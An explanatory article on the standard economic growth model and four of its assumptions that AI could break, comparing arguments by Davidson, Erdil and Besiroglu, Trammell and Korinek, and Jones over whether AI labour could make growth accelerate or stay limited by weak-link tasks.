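# Four assumptions of the standard growth model that AI could break: slow labour growth, costly innovation, costly coordination and scarce expertise

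## The standard growth model and its four premises

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of a year's output divided by the population, and growth theory tries to explain how fast that figure rises. The standard models assume that the workforce grows slowly, that new ideas take ever more research to find, that people are costly to coordinate and that expertise is scarce. Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect all four assumptions, because copying a trained AI system costs far less than raising and educating a person. How much growth would change depends on how much the standard explanation relies on each assumption.

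### What the theory has to explain

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2015) put the average at 2.03 percent between 1870 and 2007. GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, adjusted for inflation. The growth rate varied, averaging 1.76 percent before 1929, 2.50 percent between 1950 and 1973, and 1.82 percent over the next two decades. Even the Great Depression, which cut GDP per person by nearly 20 percent in four years, did not permanently change the trend. Such steady growth is recent, as incomes in the West only roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820.

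Steady growth is one of the two Kaldor facts, regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in the 1950s. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, state them as a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant share of output going to labour. The labour share has been less steady than growth. In the US data that Jones used, workers received 65.8 percent of business income on average between 1948 and 2000, but 61.3 percent by 2012.

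Over the same 150 years, Americans adopted electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and none of these visibly changed the trend. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, raises the possibility that the country needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. The theory of ideas, described below, predicts something close to this.

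### Why machines alone cannot keep incomes rising

The textbook explanation of growth goes back to 1956, when the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, described an economy that saves part of its output and turns it into capital. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published the same basic model that year (Dimand and Spencer, 2009, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*), but Solow's version became the standard. Economists had studied growth since Adam Smith's day, but Boianovsky and Hoover, in *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics*, date its analysis with formal models to the middle of the twentieth century. People sometimes call Solow's model classical, but economists call it neoclassical. In the older classical theory of Smith and David Ricardo, population responded to income while land stayed fixed. Solow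 declined to go "wholly classical" in that way and took population growth as given.

In its usual modern form the model has two equations:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

K′ = sY − δK

Y is output per year. K is the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other things that people make for use in production. L is the number of workers. A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined capital and labour, scaled here so that doubling A raises output as much as doubling L. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. In competitive markets it also equals the share of income that capital owners receive, about a third in the postwar United States. In the second equation, K′ is the change in the capital stock over a year, s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

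Suppose that α is one third, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Hold A and the number of workers fixed, and choose units so that one unit of capital per worker yields one unit of output per worker.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Invested that year | Worn out that year | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% |
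| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |

With eight times the capital, each worker produces only twice as much, while wear and tear rises eightfold. At 8 units of capital per worker, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. Saving more only raises the level at which this happens. If people save 40 percent of their income instead of 20, capital per worker settles at about 23 units and output per worker at about 2.8, which is 41 percent more than before. A growing workforce does not raise output per worker either, because each new worker also needs equipment.

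Growth in A keeps output per worker rising. Capital can grow at a steady rate only if the ratio of output to capital is steady, so output and capital must grow at the same rate. By the first equation, the growth rate of output is α times the growth rate of capital, plus (1 − α) times the sum of the growth rates of A and L. When output and capital grow at the same rate, α cancels out, and output grows at the sum of the growth rates of A and L. Output per worker therefore grows at the same rate as A.

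The American record fits this fairly well. In the accounts that Jones compiled for private business, output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Growth in capital relative to output contributed 0.1 points of that, changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more schooling, 0.3 points, and productivity 2.0 points, or about 80 percent. The model's fit to the Kaldor facts is less impressive than it looks, though, because the labour share stays constant only because α is a constant, and growth stays constant only if A happens to grow at a constant rate, which Solow did not explain.

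### Where new ideas come from

Semi-endogenous growth theory holds that ideas drive growth but get harder to find, so steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. The theory starts from what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million office workers need a million computers, but one spreadsheet program can serve them all. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, and the stock depends on how many people look for new ones.

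Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the central equation, here with a constant θ added for scale:

A′ = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

A′ is the yearly addition to A, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how strongly the flow of ideas responds to the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, there is a parallelisation penalty, meaning that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas because they duplicate one another's work. With λ at one half, for instance, twice as many researchers produce 41 percent more ideas. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

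Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of productivity, A′/A = θ R^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then R^λ rises at the rate λn. If A grows at rate g, then A^(−β) falls at the rate βg. The two movements cancel when λn = βg, so steady growth is

g = λn/β.

If λ = 1 and β = 3, roughly what Jones infers from aggregate US data, and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year along with the workforce, then g is 1 percent divided by 3, or about 0.3 percent a year. For 2 percent growth, the number of researchers would have to rise by 6 percent a year, doubling about every twelve years.

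Neither θ nor the size of R appears in the formula for g, so a one-time increase in the number of researchers, or in their productivity, raises the level of income permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Suppose an economy is growing steadily at 1 percent and its research workforce doubles overnight. With the same λ and β, productivity growth jumps to 2 percent, and half of the extra growth is gone after about 14 years. A eventually ends up about 26 percent higher than it would have been. Growth rises permanently only if the number of researchers keeps growing at a faster rate, or if λ or β changes.

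Jones attributes the gap between this 0.3 percent and the 2 percent in the record to sources of growth that cannot last. Of the 2 points since the 1950s, rising education supplied about 0.5 and a larger share of people in work about 0.2. A better allocation of talent and resources supplied perhaps 0.3, as women and Black Americans entered professions that had excluded them. Growth in the share of people who do research supplied 0.7, and population growth supplied the remaining 0.3. Every source except population growth must eventually run out, because people cannot spend more than all their time in school and the share who do research cannot exceed 100 percent.

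Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between research and population is uncertain because nobody measures research effort well. The calculation also makes the constancy of US growth look partly accidental, since temporary sources of growth need not add up to 2 percent decade after decade. Some of these sources seem to be fading. Years of schooling have levelled off for recent generations, and growth in US research employment slowed from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018.

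If the number of researchers shrinks, the stock of ideas, A, approaches a ceiling. For example, if A is initially growing at 1 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, A will never rise more than about 59 percent above its starting level. The combined birth rate of the high-income countries is already below the level that keeps a population stable.

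### How easily one input replaces another

All of this assumes that capital can replace labour only up to a point. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. If a taxi firm has ten drivers and ten cars, ten more cars add almost nothing without people to drive them, however cheap the cars become, so σ between cars and drivers is close to zero. If the cars can drive themselves, each new one does the work of a car and a driver. The firm will then switch from drivers to cars as soon as cars are cheaper, so σ is very high.

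Solow's production function, in the form above, has σ equal to 1, so when wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 10 percent less labour per machine and labour's share of income does not change. If σ is below 1, the input that grows slowly takes a rising share of income and limits total output. If σ is above 1, the plentiful input can sustain growth on its own, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the current value of σ for capital and labour at no more than 1.

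Solow worked through a case with σ equal to 2, in which output is Y = (a√K + √L)² and a is a constant, so capital can produce output without any workers. If a² is 0.25, people save 20 percent of output, and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, capital alone supports growth of 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percent a year. That is faster than the workforce grows, so income per worker rises without limit, eventually by about 4 percent a year, even though A never changes. The conclusion that only better ideas can sustain growth therefore holds when σ is low enough, but not in general. Whether σ stays low once machines can do what workers do is an empirical question.

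### The four premises

Solow began his 1956 paper by calling an assumption "crucial" if a theory's conclusions depend on it sensitively. He then showed that the unstable growth in earlier models came from one such assumption, that capital and labour combine only in fixed proportions. The standard model also has four crucial assumptions, two explicit in its equations and two implicit in the meaning of A and L.

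Slow labour growth is the premise that the supply of workers follows population and does not respond to investment. Solow set the growth of the labour force from outside the model, and noted in passing that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". Capital is an accumulable factor, meaning that people can increase it by investing output in it. Human labour is not accumulable, but AI workers (running copies of an AI system, with their computing hardware) could be, because firms could use the proceeds from existing ones to build more. The same premise keeps n small in the idea equation.

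Costly innovation is the premise that β is above zero, so each further 1% gain in productivity takes more research than the last. The size of β is disputed. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), reports that Teresa Fort and colleagues found no decline in the yield of research in company data. But in the semi-endogenous account some such effect must exist, or the great expansion of research over the past century would have made growth speed up.

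Coordination is harder to find in the model because Solow set the model up so that it would not matter. He needed output to double when capital and labour both double, but real firms' cost per unit usually starts to rise beyond some size. In a footnote, Solow therefore let the economy expand by adding identical firms, each of the best size, instead of letting any one firm grow. This preserves the doubling but leaves out why a best size exists. Economists who study the firm look for the reason in two kinds of cost. Ronald Coase argued that it lies in the cost of managing people compared with the cost of dealing with outsiders. The other is the cost of getting specialists to work together, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated as the limit on the division of labour.

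The premise of costly coordination is that an economy loses output to communication, handoffs, supervision and conflicting aims whenever many people work together. The equations represent this loss as a lower A. Research suffers the same kind of loss, which is one reason λ may be below 1.

L counts workers as if they were alike, so fuller versions of the model multiply it by human capital, the skill that people gain from schooling and practice. Scarce expertise is the premise that this skill is slow to build and stays with the person who has it. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s had almost 14, and each year raised a worker's output by something like 5 to 7 percent, but every child still starts from nothing. Jones concludes that ever better researchers probably could not take the place of ever more researchers. For that to work, a child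 whose parents had twice the human capital would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence for that. Training and opportunity are scarce as well as talent, and fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers.

Of the four premises, slow labour growth and costly innovation set the long-run growth rate, because g depends only on λ, n and β. Coordination costs and scarce expertise mostly affect the level of income, so relaxing them would raise income a lot but speed up growth only temporarily, except where better coordination raises λ. This temporary growth can last for decades. On Jones's figures, more schooling and better use of talent and resources account for about 0.8 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s.

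### Three views of growth with AI

Economists disagree about which of these premises AI will break, and how soon. One view is that AI labour that firms can accumulate like machinery would make growth accelerate sharply. Trammell and Korinek set out this argument, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to research. A second view, found in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) and *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), is that growth may well accelerate, but only slowly, because essential tasks that improve slowly ("weak links") limit total output however fast the other tasks improve. A third view is that slow adoption by firms and limits on spending will keep growth in single digits.

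## The case that cheap AI labour makes growth accelerate sharply

If firms could buy AI workers as they buy machines, labour could be accumulated like capital, and capital would no longer run into diminishing returns. Three works make the fullest case that growth would then accelerate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the long history of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weigh three arguments in favour against nine objections. Trammell and Korinek put the competing models into a common form. The first two are about whether AI could cause explosive growth, meaning world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years. Erdil and Besiroglu measure the 30 percent from the highest output of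 any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster does not count.

### Labour that firms can buy

In the standard model, doubling capital per worker from one unit to two raised output by only 26 percent, because the number of workers stayed the same. Suppose instead that an AI worker can do any job a person can, and costs c units of output to build. Firms now divide their capital K between ordinary machines and AI workers. If they put a fraction f of it into AI workers, they have fK/c of them, alongside (1 − f)K of machines. Leave out human workers, whose number soon becomes small by comparison, and the production function becomes

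Y = [(1 − f)K]^α [AfK/c]^(1−α) = BK, with B = (1 − f)^α (Af/c)^(1−α).

The two exponents on K add up to 1, so diminishing returns disappear and doubling capital doubles output. Trammell and Korinek describe the multiplier B as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Substituting Y = BK into the equation for saving and wear gives K′ = (sB − δ)K. Capital and output therefore grow indefinitely at the rate sB − δ, even without new ideas.

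How fast that is depends on three numbers. With a quarter of output saved (s = 0.25), the formula gives:

| B | Capital that wears out each year (δ) | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |

Growth in the first row is close to today's rate, although machines do all the work. Its B is also close to the US ratio of output to capital, which was about 0.29 in 2019. AI workers that replaced people perfectly but cost a lot would therefore change the growth rate very little. Their cost matters because B depends on c. If α is one third, halving the cost of an AI worker raises B by 59 percent, which lifts growth in the first row from 3.3 to 8.2 percent. Cutting the cost to about a fifth lifts growth to 20 percent.

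Durability matters as much, because computer chips become obsolete within a few years. A depreciation rate (δ) of 20 percent is therefore more realistic for AI workers than the 5 percent typical of buildings and machinery. At that rate, an economy with B equal to 1 uses four fifths of its investment to replace old hardware. With B at one third, the stock of AI workers would shrink. If two thirds of capital were chips and one third were longer-lived machines, the combined stock would depreciate at 15 percent a year and grow at 10 percent when B is 1.

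Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning to estimate how cheap AI workers must be for growth to pass 30 percent. Using US figures for output, capital and employment, and a labour weight of 0.7, they find that an AI worker must cost less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output saved. If 20 percent is saved, the limit is about $15,000. This equals their estimate of the cost at 2023 hardware prices, if software were as efficient as the brain and the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost is $150,000 and the same formula gives growth of about 6 percent. Both figures leave out wear and tear and the price of robot bodies. If hardware wears out at 30 percent a year, people would have to save 40 percent of output to reach 30 percent growth with AI workers that cost $15,000.

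A σ above 1 between capital and labour is enough, as in Solow's example, so the two don't have to be perfect substitutes. Full automation can also happen without a sudden fall in the price of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider robots that can do every job but have a fixed, very high cost. Ordinary growth raises wages until hiring a person costs more than building a robot, and firms then start building robots. On this argument, growth eventually accelerates as long as such robots are possible at any price, though it might take a very long time.

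### Why growth itself would speed up

If B is constant, growth is fast but steady. But B contains A, which rises as people find new ideas, so each machine can build more machines than earlier ones could. Suppose better ideas raise B by 2 percent a year. With s at 0.25 and δ at 0.05, capital grows by 20 percent in the first year, about 25 percent a year after ten years and 45 percent a year after 35. People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

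In that calculation ideas still arrive at a fixed pace. Erdil and Besiroglu put most weight on what happens when AI workers also do the research. The idea equation from the standard theory shows why. Let A now multiply output directly, and suppose that output grows at a steady rate g. Firms can buy researchers, so research effort also grows at g, and A grows at λg/β. The inputs that people can buy contribute a further d × g, where d is the percentage by which output rises when all of those inputs rise by 1 percent. Steady growth therefore requires

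g = (d + λ/β) g.

This holds only if d + λ/β equals exactly 1. If the sum is larger, growth provides the means for faster growth, so output accelerates. If it is smaller, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, sustains it.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate λ/β at about 0.32, based on a study of US research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The natural starting point for d is 1, because a firm that copies a factory, including its machines and workers, can double its output. The sum is then about 1.32, so growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. It would accelerate with any d above about 0.68.

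Economists call this pattern hyperbolic growth. Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson replies that every growth model applies only within some range, and that this one would fail as the economy neared physical limits. It could still be informative about the decades before then.

### The precedent before birth rates fell

For most of history, labour accumulated as output grew. More output meant more food, which allowed more children to survive, and the larger population found more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson argues that this loop explains why growth sped up over the long run. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from about 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent.

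The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. On this reading, growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years because society could not turn output into more labour. AI workers would make that possible again.

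The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as the theory predicts. The chance of such a match by luck is 1 in 120, though Davidson leaves open whether something other than population explains the ranking. David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of the same loop to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model fits the broad shape of the data well, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043.

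That date deserves little weight. In Roodman's model, population still responds to output, and the model implies faster growth since 1960 than actually occurred. When Davidson anchored a similar model to the actual growth of recent decades, explosive growth came about 40 years later. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500, and many economic historians see a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, which happened faster than Roodman's model can easily explain.

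Davidson tested whether growth stopped accelerating because research ran into steeper diminishing returns in the twentieth century, rather than because birth rates fell. He changed one assumption at a time in several models. When more output led to more labour, growth accelerated even under the steep diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. Growth stayed steady when population grew independently of output, even if returns were much more favourable. So in these models, the fall in birth rates ended the acceleration.

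Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. This estimate combines a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. An appendix gives a less cautious overall figure of about 30 percent.

### Automating production, research or both

Much of the effect comes from automating production. Trammell and Korinek find that if AI replaces people only in production, and research continues at its old pace, the growth rate rises steeply and workers' share of income falls towards zero. This is the Y = BK economy with a rising B.

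Automation might also be only partial, with machines building more machines while people remain necessary for consumer goods and services. If capital then grows at 20 percent a year and has a weight of one third in making consumer goods, consumption grows at 6.7 percent a year, which is far above the historical rate but well short of explosive.

Automating only research has a less certain effect. The number of AI researchers then depends on how much hardware the economy can afford, and human labour still limits the output that pays for that hardware. As A rises, output rises and society can buy more research, which partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The formula for steady growth changes from λn/β to λn/(β − λ). If λ/β is one third, long-run growth rises only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If population grows by 1 percent a year, the gain is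 less than 0.2 percentage points.

The temporary effect could be much larger, because the research workforce could multiply quickly before that limit applied. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software matched the brain's efficiency. The capacity of the chips had been doubling every ten months. A burst of research might also produce the machines that automate production, and the temporary acceleration would then lead into a lasting one. If λ is larger than β in automated research, as it may be for chips and software, research could produce hyperbolic growth even without automated factories.

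When both are automated, the two loops reinforce each other. In the semi-endogenous model, growth is then hyperbolic for any value of β, unless an input that nobody can produce limits it.

### Partial automation and the GATE simulation

Explosive growth might not require machines to do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which people keep a fraction u of tasks while machines do the rest in almost unlimited quantity. Once workers have moved into the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of u^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ now measures substitution between tasks. If people keep 10 percent of tasks and σ is one half, output rises a hundredfold, and growth would average more than 30 percent a year if the transition took less than about 17 years. If people keep 25 percent and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold, and the transition would have to take less than eight years for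 growth to average that much.

Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the others. It assumes near-infinite machine labour, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. Nobody knows what u will be, and the boost ends when automation stops. The main dispute with economists who stress weak links is also about how tightly the remaining tasks would hold back output.

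Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, presented a larger simulation of the transition in *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts. The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts computing power into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of AI workers available for them. The third combines AI, people and capital to produce output, part of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time, and expanding capital too quickly costs extra.

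In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default simulation may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles at once: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot move to new tasks when AI automates theirs. With 40 percent of tasks automated, growth still reached 12 percent a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

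These results depend on the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. By comparison, the amount announced for Stargate, OpenAI's multi-year data-centre project, is $500 billion. The first two obstacles together lower the share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap between modelled and actual investment. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may see something the model leaves out. They call the default figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" to prove correct.

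*GATE* leaves out productivity growth outside AI, which lowers its growth estimates. It also leaves out any extra difficulty in automating physical tasks compared with desk work that needs the same amount of computing, which probably raises the estimates. If the model is right, the simulation is better evidence of how much growth a society could achieve by devoting a quarter of its income to AI than of what firms and governments will do.

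### The objections that its proponents take most seriously

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, given AI that can do most or all work. They rate five as "unlikely", which on their scale means 10 to 33 percent: regulation, inputs that cannot be accumulated, slow automation, AI that does not reliably do what its users want, and statistics that fail to record the growth. They give 1 to 10 percent to each of the other four, which are research that is harder than expected, a preference for goods made by people, the failure of past technologies to speed up growth, and the limits of physics.

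Regulation could work because training advanced AI takes large, visible data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that controls would have to become ever more intrusive, because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the resources needed. They also argue that governments would be tempted to relax the controls for economic and military reasons. They cite England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines, blueprints and skilled workers abroad despite the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Davidson adds that a single permissive country would be enough. The effect on world growth would be delayed, however. A country with 5 percent of world output that grew by 30 percent a year would at first add 1.5 points to world growth. If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, that country would need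 about 13 years to reach half of world output.

Land, energy and materials are the obvious inputs that investment cannot multiply. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and that sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. Suppose that resources have a fixed weight of 5 percent in production and that new ideas raise the output of given inputs by 1 percent a year. If automation increases the weight of capital from 33 to 95 percent, growth no longer accelerates unless AI also speeds up research, but its steady rate still rises from 1.5 to 20 percent a year.

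The time needed to build things is a harder constraint. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, half the rate needed for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu add delays to the Y = BK model by letting investment adjust gradually to what people save, and conclude that growth falls only slightly. This holds in their equations for short delays. If half the adjustment takes six months, growth of 30 percent falls to 25 percent. If it takes two years, growth falls to 19 percent, well short of explosive.

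Slow automation would spread the gains over a longer time. A ten-thousandfold rise in output averages only 12 percent a year if it takes 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, and over 35 years the same rise averages 30 percent a year. They also expect the largest gains near the end, when automation removes the last bottlenecks. Unreliable AI would similarly slow growth, because people would have to keep supervising it and making decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could well prevent explosive growth if people were left with a quarter of all tasks and σ were one third.

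Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66 percent, if AI that can do most or all work arrives. If the nine objections to explosive growth were independent, the middle of each one's probability range would imply only about a 24 percent chance that none of them holds. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chance is higher because several objections depend on the same facts. For instance, if very capable AI is good at finding ways around obstacles, many of the objections weaken together.

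Davidson also gives some weight to the lack of early signs. William Nordhaus looked for seven patterns in US data that should precede a growth explosion driven by information technology. Five were absent, and the other two were changing so slowly that they implied an explosion around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the data to 2025 does not change these results, but that such statistics would give little warning of an acceleration that began in AI research.

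### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond challenged the mathematics in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In Y = BK, the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in again and growth without new ideas eventually stops, while if it is slightly higher, output grows towards infinity. Hammond calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of this sensitivity, and economists usually distrust a result that holds only when a parameter has one exact value.

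Whether the exponent is 0.95 or 1 matters for the very distant future but much less for the next few decades. With an exponent of 1, the economy with s at 0.25, δ at 0.05 and B at 1 grows by 20 percent a year. With an exponent of 0.95, growth slows, but capital has to increase more than 27,000-fold before its growth rate falls to 10 percent. An exponent of 0.68 makes a great difference, because the rate then halves after only a fivefold increase in capital.

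The knife-edge condition also disappears once AI does research, because growth then accelerates for any d above 0.68. Davidson finds similar thresholds, between about two thirds and three quarters, in several models that include a fixed supply of land.

Davidson also replies that constant growth is itself a knife-edge case in most theories that try to explain it. In the idea equation, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth only if β is exactly zero. Growth dies away if β is slightly above zero and explodes if it is slightly below. Semi-endogenous theory avoids this by relying on exponential population growth, which the United Nations does not expect to last through this century. Steady 2 percent growth is therefore no safer a theoretical prediction than acceleration or stagnation.

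Hammond could reply with newer models, in which new products absorb the gains. If a pizzeria keeps getting more productive, it eventually makes more pizza than people want. Customers then turn to hamburgers, which better ideas about pizza do not help to make. In a full model by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms spread research more thinly, at exactly the rate that keeps growth constant. Davidson finds two of the model's implications hard to believe: that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Peretto confirmed that a small change to how firms' fixed costs rise with technology would end the constant growth, so this model may also depend on a knife-edge condition.

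The objection is stronger as a doubt about the measured values. Hammond expects the return to research, λ/β, to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, rather than stay at 0.32. If it dropped to 0.05, d would have to exceed 0.95 for growth to accelerate, and a resource share of 5 percent would be enough to prevent that. Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β in an economy with human researchers, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that no theoretical argument can settle how high d would be in an automated economy.

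## The case that the slowest tasks hold growth back

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise a hundredfold even if people still did a tenth of all tasks. Charles Jones and his co-authors use the same kind of model but expect far smaller gains over the next few decades. They argue that even if AI made most work nearly free, growth could still rise only slowly as long as people had to do some essential tasks at the old pace.

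Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development (1993) describes how one weak part limits a whole process. According to Conversable Economist, the theory was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a launch in record cold because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle. Jones gives the example of the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service. Failure at any of these can destroy much of the product's value, however good the others are.

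Jones's main historical evidence is computing. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run or which hypothesis to test. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

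### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. In their model, machines take over tasks at an assumed pace, and neither people nor machines get better at any given task. They concluded that bottlenecks may limit growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

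Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let the productivity of people and machines differ between tasks and change over time. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance and a term for general productivity, their task model has two equations:

Y = [Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i = m_i K_i + h_i L_i

Y_i is the output of task i, and K_i and L_i are the machines and workers that firms assign to it. One machine produces m_i units of the task and one worker produces h_i. Because the second equation adds their output together, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The first equation combines the tasks. σ again measures substitution between them, and every task is essential when σ is below 1.

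With two tasks and σ equal to one half, the first equation becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If two workers each produce 2 units at their own task, total output is 1. If a machine then does the first task in unlimited quantity at no cost, the term 1/Y₁ falls to zero and total output rises to 2. Further improvement in the first task cannot raise it above that. If the first worker moves to the second task, Y₂ and total output both double to 4.

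The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, and the other inputs stay where they are, output rises by the factor

(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

If the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, and are as good at them as those already there, the inputs to those tasks rise by a factor of 1/(1−s). Output rises by that factor again, so the total becomes

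(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When s and σ are both one half, the first formula gives the 2 in the example and the second gives the 4. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain comes from the second formula. If no workers moved to other tasks, the same automation would raise output only tenfold.

### What free software or free thinking would add

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Making it free would bring small gains under any of these assumptions, but the gains from making half of all inputs free vary enormously depending on the assumption.

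| Share of costs that becomes free | σ | Gain if other inputs stay put | Gain if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 2% (software) | 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 100% | 300% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

Jones's published GDP gains are 2 percent from free software and, as Conversable Economist reports, 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour, which is assumed to make up 50 percent of economic inputs. Both figures are consistent with holding other inputs fixed, but the first requires σ to be 0.5 and the second requires 0.2. In his slides, Jones generalises the software result, saying that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP. This holds only when the share is small and σ is 0.5.

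Jones and Tonetti give a similar example, in which cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP and σ is 0.3. Their formula also gives a gain of about 19 percent, although they report 18. If the freed workers moved to other tasks, the gain would be 78 percent.

For cognitive work, the result depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. If inputs stay in place, half of the economy's resources add nothing once AI does their tasks. That may describe the first few years fairly well, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician, but it describes several decades poorly. The 19 percent is therefore better read as a short-run figure.

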